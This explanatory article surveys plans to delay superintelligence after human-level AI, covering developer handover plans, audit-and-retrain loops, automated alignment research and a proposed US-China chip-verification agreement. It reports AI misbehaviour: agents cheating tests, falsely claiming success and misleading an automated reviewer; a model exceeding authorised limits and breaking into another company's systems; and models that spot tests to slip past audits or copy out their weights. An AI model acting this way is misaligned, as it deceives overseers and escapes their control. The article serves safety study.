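# Governance plans for restricting superintelligence after human-level AI

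## Human-level AI, superintelligence and the three restrictions

Plans to restrict superintelligence cover the period just after AI systems match skilled people at most intellectual work. The researchers, companies and legislators behind these plans mostly accept that AI will reach that level, but they want to prevent a quick move from there to systems far beyond any human. The plans combine three restrictions: developers build systems trustworthy enough to take over work and decisions, governments delay anything more capable, and few people can obtain the models themselves. Researchers published plans of this kind in 2025, and AI companies and legislators added their own proposals in late 2026.

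### Terms

*Human-level AI* is AI that does most intellectual work about as well as skilled humans. If asked why a firm's sales fell in one region, it would gather the figures, write to the branch managers, run the analysis and deliver a report as good as a competent analyst's. "Most" and "skilled" are open to interpretation, and each plan sets the threshold differently. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Chess programs have long outplayed every grandmaster, but only at chess. A superintelligence would outperform the best humans by a similar margin in physics, programming, military planning and persuasion.

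The *model weights* are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, stored as files. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model and alter it, for instance by training away its refusal to help with a cyberattack. A model whose developer lets anyone download the weights is an *open-weight model*, and the developer cannot take back copies that people have downloaded.

*Compute* is the computing capacity used to train or run AI. Engineers measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them a single addition or multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for every token (a word or fragment of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about

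6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A training run of about 6 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) would take about 190 years on one chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about a week on 10,000 such chips running continuously. Several plans state their limits in FLOP because runs of this size need a great many chips in one place.

*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers intend. A coding system that is supposed to repair a program but instead edits the tests so that the broken program passes is poorly aligned, however capable it is. *Deference* means letting AI systems do work or make decisions without humans checking each step, because people judge the systems trustworthy. A laboratory defers when an AI system picks next month's experiments, runs them and changes the training code while the staff read a summary. People can misjudge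 whether a system is trustworthy, or defer before they have judged it because a rival is ahead.

An *intelligence explosion* is rapid AI progress driven by AI systems that do the research on their successors. For example, AI systems might produce several generations of models in a year, each a better researcher than the last. Journalists often use the term *recursive self-improvement*, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human intervention.

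### Why the next step worries people more

AI research is intellectual work, so a human-level system can do it. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes the resulting feedback loop. A laboratory uses its model for coding and experiments, so the next model arrives sooner. That model does a larger share of the work, so the one after it arrives even sooner. Each round leaves less time to check a model before it helps build another.

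The time available for safety checks can run out quickly. Suppose, as an invented example, that the first successor takes twelve months to build and each new model cuts the time for the next by a third. The first five generations then take 12, 8, 5.3, 3.6 and 2.4 months. If a thorough safety check takes three months, the fifth model is finished before the check on the fourth.

The checks also get harder as models become more capable. Developers train a model partly by rewarding output that someone or something judges to be good. While the model is about as capable as its supervisors, an expert can usually read the code or follow the proof. Past that level, the expert increasingly has to rely on how the result looks, so training rewards whatever looks right, including results that deceive the judge. A model trained this way might pass every test its developers can devise and still have aims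 they never intended. If it then designs its successor, humans must evaluate a system they did not build, using research they cannot fully follow. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has warned investors of something similar. It "may lose visibility across certain processes" as it uses Claude to speed up its own work, according to a filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

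The loop could also stall. Anthropic has sketched three futures, which The Decoder, a technology news site, summarises: progress flattens, perhaps for want of chips or energy; efficiency keeps rising while humans set the direction; or recursive self-improvement becomes complete. In the middle case a rule from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, limits the gain. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole goes faster by

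1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If AI does 90% of the work a hundred times faster, the whole process speeds up only about ninefold, because the remaining 10% takes as long as before. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become the bottleneck. This limit on speed is reassuring only as long as the company keeps its reviewers, and a company in a hurry has a strong incentive to drop human review because it is the slowest step.

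Human-level AI could still be dangerous. If the world's computers could run billions of copies, their combined labour might outweigh humanity's even though no single copy outthinks an expert. But if only the number of human-level systems grew rapidly, supervisors could still understand the problem, because they could examine any one copy's work. They would lose that ability if the systems' capability grew rapidly too. The case for stopping at human-level AI, before superintelligence, rests on this difference.

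### How far AI research is automated

By Anthropic's own count, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). Anthropic said it used its own models to make the ratings, and none of the work counted as fully autonomous (EconoTimes, *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous*, 2026).

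The best outside evidence on the speed of AI progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data for the assessment. Since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's best guess was that the overall pace of progress had doubled, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez adds that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that the finding may hold only for "well-specified tasks". Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so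 outsiders have to take much of the 80% estimate on trust.

Staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model told METR that it made them about twelve times as productive, far more than the twofold gain in pace. The staff may be overestimating, or slower steps may be limiting the overall pace, as Amdahl's law predicts. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress.

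Anthropic changed its own position within three months on whether it had met a threshold in its safety policy. The threshold is two years' worth of progress in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part and further acceleration likely. In August, Anthropic's risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR calculated 1.97 from the private version of that report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the July models had already met the threshold, though most of the researchers involved on both sides were inclined to think they had not. On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold and did not seem close to replacing its whole research staff. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected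 from future models. Zinner points out that Anthropic published too little of its forecasting for anyone else to assess.

So people still run the loop, but AI does a growing share of the work in it. How long this will last is uncertain. In October the investor Ben Horowitz said that four conditions for models to build improved successors remained unmet. After METR's report, the blogger thezvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. One year of one company's scores is weak evidence for that forecast. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November that no model can yet produce the next one unaided, though AI "may be capable of it in the near future" (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*).

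### How the three restrictions depend on each other

The restriction on developers is a standard of trust. Before a laboratory defers to a system, it must have evidence that the system's aims and conduct are good enough for the job. That evidence is usually a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Governments impose the delay, which can be a *pause* (temporary), a *halt* (until stated conditions are met) or a *ban* (permanent unless repealed). Control of the weights means protecting them from theft and not openly releasing those of the most capable models.

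Building trustworthy systems requires the delay because alignment research takes time, and a company in a race has little to spare. If the next model is due in three months, a team that finds a worrying result has only that long to understand it, and the company has a commercial incentive to explain it away.

The delay in turn is of little use without trustworthy systems. A million copies of a human-level researcher, working around the clock for three months, would work about 2.2 billion hours, or more than a million working years. Developers could use that labour for alignment, security, or *verification* (checking that other parties to an agreement are keeping it), but only if they can rely on the results. Poorly aligned AI researchers might produce alignment work with flaws that no human notices, in which case the delay would make people more confident without making them safer.

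Even well-aligned AI systems will research whatever their owners assign. If AI turns out to be better at making models more capable than at making them safe, a delay that limits only new training runs could end in a larger jump in capability, because the first run afterwards would use a year's worth of accumulated discoveries. A serious delay therefore has to cover some research as well as training, and research is much harder to observe from outside than a data center.

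Both of these depend on keeping the model's weights from being stolen. A thief who copies a human-level model skips the training run and needs only the chips to run it, though he may also need the laboratory's surrounding software and working methods. He can set the copies to AI research and start a *covert project*, meaning AI development hidden from the parties to an agreement. He can also retrain the model, and then the safety case no longer applies, because it described the original. Every additional holder is one more party that the delay must bind and the inspectors must watch. If the delay is short, it may be enough for security to make a theft take many months, but a delay of many years requires much stronger security.

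Security also depends on the delay, which gives time to improve it. Protecting against outsiders is not sufficient, because a misaligned system might copy out its own weights. Concentrating the most capable models among a few people also has a drawback, because the rest of the world must trust those people as well as their models.

### From Karnofsky's playbook to the plans

Much of this reasoning was published before any laboratory could report that AI led a quarter of its research. In December 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described what he called the deployment problem in *Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022). He compared AI developers to people racing through a minefield, each hoping to be ahead, where one mine can kill them all. A developer who moves too fast may cause the catastrophe, but one who moves too slowly may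 leave a less careful developer to cause it.

He divided the task into two phases. The first was to reach AI that is powerful, "human-level-ish" and safe. The second was to keep others from deploying dangerous systems, and to keep AI aligned as it passes the human level. He hoped that in the second phase cautious developers, with safe AI working for them, would come to outnumber the incautious ones and slow or stop them. He thought it plausible that AI would quickly become very powerful relative to its supervisors, but saw no reason to put the chance above 50%.

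*Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), an interview published in July 2023, sets out Karnofsky's four-part playbook: alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful but careful AI laboratory, and information security. Three of these correspond closely to the later restrictions. Alignment research would give developers trustworthy systems, standards and monitoring could grow into a government-enforced delay, and information security protects the weights. Karnofsky found the careful laboratory hardest to defend, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether its leaders deserve trust. He disclosed that his wife was president of Anthropic.

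Karnofsky called his proposals a playbook because he did not think all of them had to work. Partial success with any one of them would help a little, even if the others failed. A plan to pause at human-level AI depends more on all its parts working, because a leak of the weights can undo the delay, and a delay without trustworthy systems may achieve little. Karnofsky also expected that a strong government might use sanctions or cyberattacks to impose standards on other countries without a treaty.

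The later plans disagree on that last point. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) relies on the threat of sabotage between rival states, while AI 2040 (July 2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is built around an agreement between the United States and China. *Keep the Future Human* and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s draft treaty, both from 2025, would stop development earlier. Other researchers started from the developer's side of the problem in 2025, asking what an AI that does research would have to be like before its human colleagues could safely hand it their work.

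## Plans for developers: an AI researcher fit to take over from humans

In *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), AI safety researcher Josh Clymer asked what Magma, an imaginary responsible developer near the front of the field, should do as AI takes over more of its research. He offered the essay as an informal summary of his views rather than polished advice to companies.

### Magma's three end points

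The plan runs until Magma reaches one of three end points. In the first, which Clymer called *human researcher obsolescence*, AI agents do the company's research and safety work well enough for the human technical staff to retire. The second is a long coordinated pause among the leading developers. In the third, *self-destruction*, Magma deliberately gives up its lead. That could be the right choice for a company that cannot make its next model safe or persuade its rivals to wait, since staying in the race would only add another dangerous model. However, a careful developer would lose its influence on the others.

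Before any of these, Magma's priorities depend on how much AI is speeding up its research. Until the speed-up is substantial, Clymer would have Magma build more capable models as fast as it can, because a developer that falls behind has little influence over the others and no leading model to use for safety work. Meanwhile, Magma spends most of its safety budget on warning people outside the company about the risks, preparing to have AI do safety research, and building extreme security.

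These preparations help with different end points, though security matters for all of them. Governments and rivals that understand the danger are more likely to agree to a pause, and staff who have practised getting useful safety research out of AI can replace themselves sooner. Once AI speeds up the research substantially, racing ahead is no longer the default, so Magma has to recognise that moment. Anthropic's November 2026 reversal on whether it had met its own acceleration threshold suggests this will be hard.

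Clymer's conditions for leaving AI development to AI agents are that the agents be at least as capable and as trustworthy as the top human experts whose work they take over. The agents need not be perfect, since human researchers also make mistakes and sometimes hide bad results. But it may not be enough for each copy of a model to meet these conditions, because the copies probably share the same blind spots, while human researchers have different weaknesses and can catch one another's errors.

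In a companion essay, *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025), Clymer argued that human safety researchers, himself included, should try to replace themselves safely with AI and leave the alignment of superintelligence to their replacements. A system about as capable as its makers is much easier to align than a superintelligence, because humans can still check most of its work. The replacements could then put far more labour into the problems that only appear in systems far beyond human level.

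Clymer accepted that things could still go wrong after the handover. Trustworthy AI researchers might fail to align a superintelligence, or their owners might build one despite the AIs' warnings. He claimed only that, by then, human technical researchers would have dealt with most of the risk they could do anything about.

### Greenblatt's Plans A to E

Magma cannot know in advance how much time it will have. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, made this time the main variable in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). He described five situations, each with less political will than the last, and a plan for each.

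| Plan | Who backs it | Time gained for safety | What happens in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many states, cooperating closely | About 10 years | Heavy investment in safety; capability rises slowly under control |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Concentrated safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months, the company's lead | Alignment work, then a quick handover to AI |
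| D | A small team inside a company | Hardly any | The team gets what safety research it can from AI on limited compute, and prepares a plausibly safe handover |
| E | Almost nobody | None | Efforts to create political will |

Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are his judgements, and nobody can check them against past cases. He thought most effort should go into Plans C and D, where the outcome depends heavily on the leaders and staff of AI companies.

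The less time a developer has, the stronger the case for deferring to AI early. A hypothetical safety team of 200 people could do 2,000 person-years of work in ten years, but only 100 in six months. To get the same amount done in six months, AI would have to supply the other 1,900 person-years, or 19 hours for every human hour. At that ratio, the staff could spot-check the AI's work but not repeat it. Under Plan A, a developer can keep humans in charge of the important judgements for years and defer only after gathering evidence from several generations of models. Under Plan C, a developer that insists on human checks throughout may use up its lead before it has learned enough to align the next system.

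AI labour does not fully make up for lost time, though. Some experiments take weeks no matter how many researchers are available, and some failures only show up after long use.

If a company waits, a less careful rival may get there first, which is the risk in Karnofsky's minefield. A company should defer to its AI system early only if the danger that the system is untrustworthy is smaller than the danger added by waiting. Waiting adds little danger under a ten-year international agreement, but it may add a lot when the company's lead is only a few months. A company under commercial pressure will be tempted to overestimate its rivals, and could then use the same argument to justify skipping almost any check.

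### Audits and retraining

If a developer does defer, it needs evidence that the system deserves it. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes a way to collect such evidence without a theory of why alignment works. In bowling, bumpers along the gutters keep a beginner's badly aimed ball on course for the pins. In the proposal, the bumpers are tests and safeguards that catch a misaligned model in time to correct it:

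1. Engineers take a model that has learned from a large body of text and *fine-tune* it, meaning that they train it further, to be helpful, harmless and honest.
2. At several points they audit it with many methods in parallel. They look for suspicious patterns in its internal workings, for example, and try to provoke bad behaviour.
3. If an audit finds a warning sign, they look for the cause in the training data, the reward function or earlier versions of the model.
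4. They rewind the training as far as necessary, change whatever seems to have caused the problem, and train again.
5. They repeat this until the audits find nothing more. If the same failure keeps coming back, they change plans and explain as best they can why alignment is not working.
6. They deploy the model gradually, keep monitoring it, and go back to the third step if the monitoring finds a serious warning sign.

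The proposal rests on the hypothesis that the audits will stop finding problems after a reasonably small number of rounds, and that a model which gets this far is very likely aligned. Anthropic gives a small example from its own work. It tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 and found *reward hacking* on coding tasks, meaning that the model scored well without doing what the task was for. Anthropic partly fixed this by changing the fine-tuning.

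Every round also selects for models that the audits fail to catch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the audits miss 5% of dangerously misaligned models and never raise a false alarm. If half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model, then a model that passes has about a 5% chance of being misaligned:

(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 0.05.

If 95% of attempts produce a misaligned model, the chance rises to about 49%:

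(0.95 × 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05) ≈ 0.49.

If a model passes its audits only after twenty failed attempts, the pass is much weaker evidence than one at the first attempt, because the failures suggest that the training method usually produces misaligned models. Anthropic thinks a developer with excellent versions of many different audits could perhaps retrain and re-audit a model thousands of times without harm, whereas with two or three audits a handful of rounds could be too many. It therefore wants researchers who know all the audits to build deliberately misaligned models and try to get them past the audits. If any model passes, the audits need improving, but if none does, that is only indirect evidence that the audits work, since researchers can try only a few of the ways a model could be misaligned.

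The proposal applies to systems at about the level of human experts. Once a model reasons about AI safety much better than its auditors, it might find a way past the audits that no human would think of. The loop also takes time. Anthropic says that if alignment turns out to be slow and expensive, competition and regulation must allow developers the time they need, but a company cannot guarantee that alone.

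### Track record and checkable work

A developer can also look at how a system has behaved in ordinary use. If the system completes *n* independent tasks without a serious failure, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that its failure rate on such tasks is below about 3/*n*. After 30,000 clean tasks, that limit is 1 in 10,000, which still allows up to 100 serious failures a day if the system runs a million tasks a day.

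The rule also assumes that future tasks will resemble past ones, which stops being true when humans defer to the system. A system that has written good code under supervision for a year has no track record of choosing a laboratory's research programme. If it is misaligned and clever, it may have behaved well only because it had nothing to gain from misbehaving on the tasks so far.

The safest tasks to hand over are the ones whose results humans can check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as correct, from fuzzy tasks, where they may not. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are crisp tasks, while deciding what the experiment implies about a future model is fuzzy. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, but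 on others human judgement is systematically wrong.

A laboratory could therefore defer to AI on crisp tasks well before it defers on the rest. But the most important decision, whether the next model is safe to use, is one of the fuzzy tasks that humans judge badly.

### Errors that pass from one generation to the next

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, examine a plan much like Clymer's. Humans and copies of Agent *N* study the next model, Agent *N* + 1, and estimate

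P(Agent *N* + 1 is not scheming | evidence),

where scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent *N* + 1, which then helps to assess Agent *N* + 2. The hope is that each step is small enough for the current agent to manage. Bowkis and colleagues grant that the first agent is not scheming and that nobody sabotages the research. They argue that the plan could still end with a misaligned superintelligence that everyone believes to be safe.

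Their first reason is that researchers cannot measure what they care about, because they cannot put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm just to see whether it does. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how well the results apply to the real case. The model may behave differently when it has real power, or on work that nobody can grade.

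The second reason is that pieces of evidence overlap. Suppose a developer runs six audits, each of which misses 30% of dangerous models. If the audits fail independently, a dangerous model has a 0.3⁶ chance of passing all six, or about 0.07%. But if 10% of dangerous models can tell when they are being tested and behave well during tests, at least 10% will pass, however many audits the developer adds. These numbers are invented, but a safety assessment can be badly wrong in this way even when every result in it is correct.

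Human research has both problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-generated research to make them worse. Training on human approval doesn't remove the mistakes that reviewers miss, and AI systems also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Copies of one model tend to make similar mistakes, and they can produce more research than people can read. Eventually, the arguments may be too hard for humans to follow.

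Current AI models already sometimes cheat or misreport their results. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples, according to developers' figures cited by Bowkis and colleagues. Testers caught these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible.

An error in alignment research may not be exposed until a dangerous system is deployed, whereas in most sciences later work exposes earlier errors. Errors can also build up over generations of models. If each assessment has a 95% chance of being right and a wrong one spoils everything after it, the chance that ten in a row are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The true odds could be better if each trustworthy generation is also a better assessor, or worse if the models change faster than the methods for judging them.

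Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. One is to train agents on tasks that humans can grade and rely on the agents' good conduct carrying over to tasks that humans cannot grade. Researchers would have to predict whether it does, because they could not check directly. The other, *scalable oversight*, is to help humans judge difficult work, for example by splitting it into parts they can assess or by having AI systems argue against each other. Existing oversight methods do not handle overlapping evidence well. More time would help with either approach, which is a reason to prefer Plan A or B to Plan C.

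### Automated alignment research with a score to improve

Researchers have tested how much of this work AI can already do. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic project, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents try to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, and the agents outperformed human researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) then had agents try to mitigate ten common failures, including deception, *sycophancy* (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and reward hacking.

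For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, and used it to train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five tests, and the agent tried again. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

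(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

The researchers combined these shares with a geometric mean (the *k*th root of the product of *k* shares), so an agent that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. They rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They also kept one test hidden from the agents.

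The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. They also improved results on the hidden test for all ten failures and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents could optimise only one test, the improvement did not carry over. If the training tests are varied enough, good conduct can therefore extend to other tests, at least similar ones.

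Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the best AI method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, while six human proposals closed an average of 20%. The agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, a much smaller lead.

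The comparison favours the agents, because the humans submitted an idea and could not revise it, while each AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct contest. It does show that an agent costing about $4 an hour can try far more methods than a researcher paid $150. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference to the results.

In a smaller experiment, the most relevant to a handover, a weaker model worked on a stronger one. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This resembles one step from Agent *N* to Agent *N* + 1, but an easy one, because the two models were close in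 general capability (156 and 158 on one index) and the final comparison used the same score that Sonnet 5 was trying to raise. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive heavy further training on other tasks.

The agents also cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 proposed methods, or 2.4%. In most of these cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a forbidden step. None of the 39 became a reported result. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning. It warns that future models may not.

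A second version of the paper has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). "Well-characterized" is an important limit, because the agents did well on failures that humans had already identified and built tests for. A developer that defers to AI also needs it to find failures nobody has thought of, where it has no test score to improve.

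### Research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and extra money for chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers, having spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

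They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including reviewing the literature, repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses were close to the authors' own. But they dropped good ideas after small, weak tests and then presented the failure as a finding. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

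The agents also made poor use of useful criticism. A copy of the model that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have started again. Kirgis and colleagues reran one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failings. The agents lacked judgement rather than honesty, since Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking and the agents had given up attractive claims when the data went against them.

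Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work and may have preferred their own approach. Still, the results fit those of Chen and colleagues, since nearly the same model did well when a program scored its work and badly when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer. By Clymer's standard, these agents were not yet capable enough to take over open-ended research, even if they were trustworthy.

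That is only partly reassuring. Kirgis and colleagues say that nobody knows how much of AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on steadily improving a score. If it is mostly improving scores, AI could speed up capability research a great deal while alignment research is still held up by the need for human judgement. Bowkis and colleagues expect something like this, because capability is usually easy to measure and alignment is not. Experts could also easily tell that the papers in these two cases were bad, but the danger that Bowkis and colleagues describe begins when the papers look good.

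### Monitoring the newest models

Deference also requires that developers can still see what a system is doing, and the latest evidence on this is less encouraging. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, is harder to monitor. This weakens the safeguard that caught the cheating agents in Anthropic's study, since a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can only catch misbehavior that appears in that reasoning. It also makes a track record weaker evidence, because some failures may be missing from it.

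Later that month Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had sometimes gone beyond what its users had authorised. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI's tests found the problem before the public release, as a safeguard should. But an AI researcher that is free to choose and run its own experiments needs to respect the limits of its authority even when nobody is checking, and GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably do so in tests of this behavior.

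## AI 2040: the agreement between the United States and China and how it would be checked

A company can delay superintelligence for safety research only as long as its lead over the next company lasts. AI 2040 describes how the United States and China could together gain about a decade for that research. The AI Futures Project, whose best-known member is the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in July 2026 as "a recommendation, not a prediction". It is a year-by-year story that runs to 2040, with more than a dozen supplements. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted.

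AI 2040 assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, while every other country behaves as it plausibly would and cheats when it would benefit. This lets the team examine whether the agreement could survive a hostile partner, but it leaves open how an American government would come to want the agreement. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance that something like it happens at 5% to 20%, according to an interview with him (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

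Scott Alexander summarised the agreement in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He wrote some of the scenario's text but is not a co-author. His summary is sympathetic, and most of its estimates come from the scenario's team.

### Why China might agree

In the story, a series of alarming advances in the late 2020s convinces American officials that they have lost control of AI development. They are afraid to slow down alone, because China would carry on and might overtake them, so the president offers China a joint system of regulation. According to Astral Codex Ten, Chinese leaders have the same worries about the speed of change and the risk of catastrophe. They are also losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve their position.

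China has a large disadvantage in chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has computing capacity equivalent to about 2.8 million of Nvidia's H100s, a widely used AI chip, out of roughly 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide.

An example with invented numbers shows why the two countries might accept a tie for different reasons. Suppose winning the race is worth 1 to a country and losing is worth 0. China has a 20% chance of winning, the United States has 80%, and there is a 40% chance that the race ends in a catastrophe worth 0 to both. Racing is then worth 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 to China and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 to the United States. If a tie is worth 0.5 to each, both should take it. But if the risk of catastrophe is only 10%, racing is worth 0.72 to the United States, so it should refuse the tie. China would want the tie in either case because it is behind, while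 the American decision depends on how likely a catastrophe seems.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that this treats China as a single decision-maker. Ordinary Chinese people might become much richer under the agreement, but Xi Jinping and his circle, who would decide whether to sign, would lose power over them. Another reader replied that these leaders would be in far more danger if the United States reached superintelligence first. That is a good reason to sign only if they believe superintelligence is coming, and the same reader thought they still saw AI as an ordinary economic and military technology.

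Kokotajlo expects the two governments to keep working together rather than just sign a treaty. He told Rodriguez and Cox that the arrangement would look more like the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War, when officials coordinated constantly while the Soviets spied on the American atomic bomb project. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese developers largely build on American progress.

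### The steps of the agreement

Since neither government trusts the other, the agreement has to work even if both cheat as hard as they can. Each government first declares where its AI chips are. Most of the chips are in data centers that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, so they are hard to hide. Astral Codex Ten predicts that investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

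The two governments then take joint control of the supply of new chips. This step looks feasible because few companies can design advanced AI chips and few factories can make them. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Under the agreement, manufacturers sell only to licensed customers, and auditors in the factories check where every chip goes.

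Both old and new chips go to licensed data centers, which the scenario calls whitesites. Each country sends auditors to the other's sites to check that monitoring equipment is in place and nobody has tampered with it.

All new training runs pause while the governments negotiate permanent rules. Companies can still run their existing models, so customers keep the services they use. The pause also makes inspection easier, because inspectors only have to tell training from ordinary use and do not yet have to decide which training is safe.

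Training then resumes under a shared limit on how capable models can be. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek still develop and sell models, and people everywhere can use them. Both countries raise the limit at the same time and by the same amount, until they pause again in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. Other countries follow the same rules in return for data centers on their territory, a share of the wealth and access to the models.

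### How many chips inspectors could find

Kokotajlo's team estimates that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips. Astral Codex Ten applies this figure both to the world's chips and to China's alone. Based on ChinaTalk's totals, the 1.5% not found would be 300,000 H100-equivalents if the figure covers the world's chips and 42,000 if it covers only China's.

The scenario's supplement on covert projects suggests that 1.5% is a cautious figure. It estimates with 80% confidence that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the agreement, could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

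Kokotajlo later told Rodriguez and Cox that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centers that governments could declare. This is a different measure from the 98.5%, which is the share of chips that investigators would find. Both figures come from the same team, so neither independently supports the other.

Smuggling partly tests how well sales records can trace chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about 3% of ChinaTalk's world total, twice the 1.5% that AI 2040 expects investigators to miss. Sales records therefore fail quite often when buyers lie about who will use the chips. But many smuggled chips may be running in ordinary Chinese data centers, where inspectors could find them if they had access. AI 2040's 98.5% estimate relies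 on that access as well as on sales records.

Hidden chips also need electricity. If each H100 draws its rated 700 watts, 300,000 of them need 210 megawatts, not counting cooling. A covert project would probably spread them over many sites, and engineers are getting better at training one model across several data centers. Inspectors searching for a single huge building could miss such a project, so the agreement depends on tracking chips from the time they leave the factory.

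### Telling training from ordinary use

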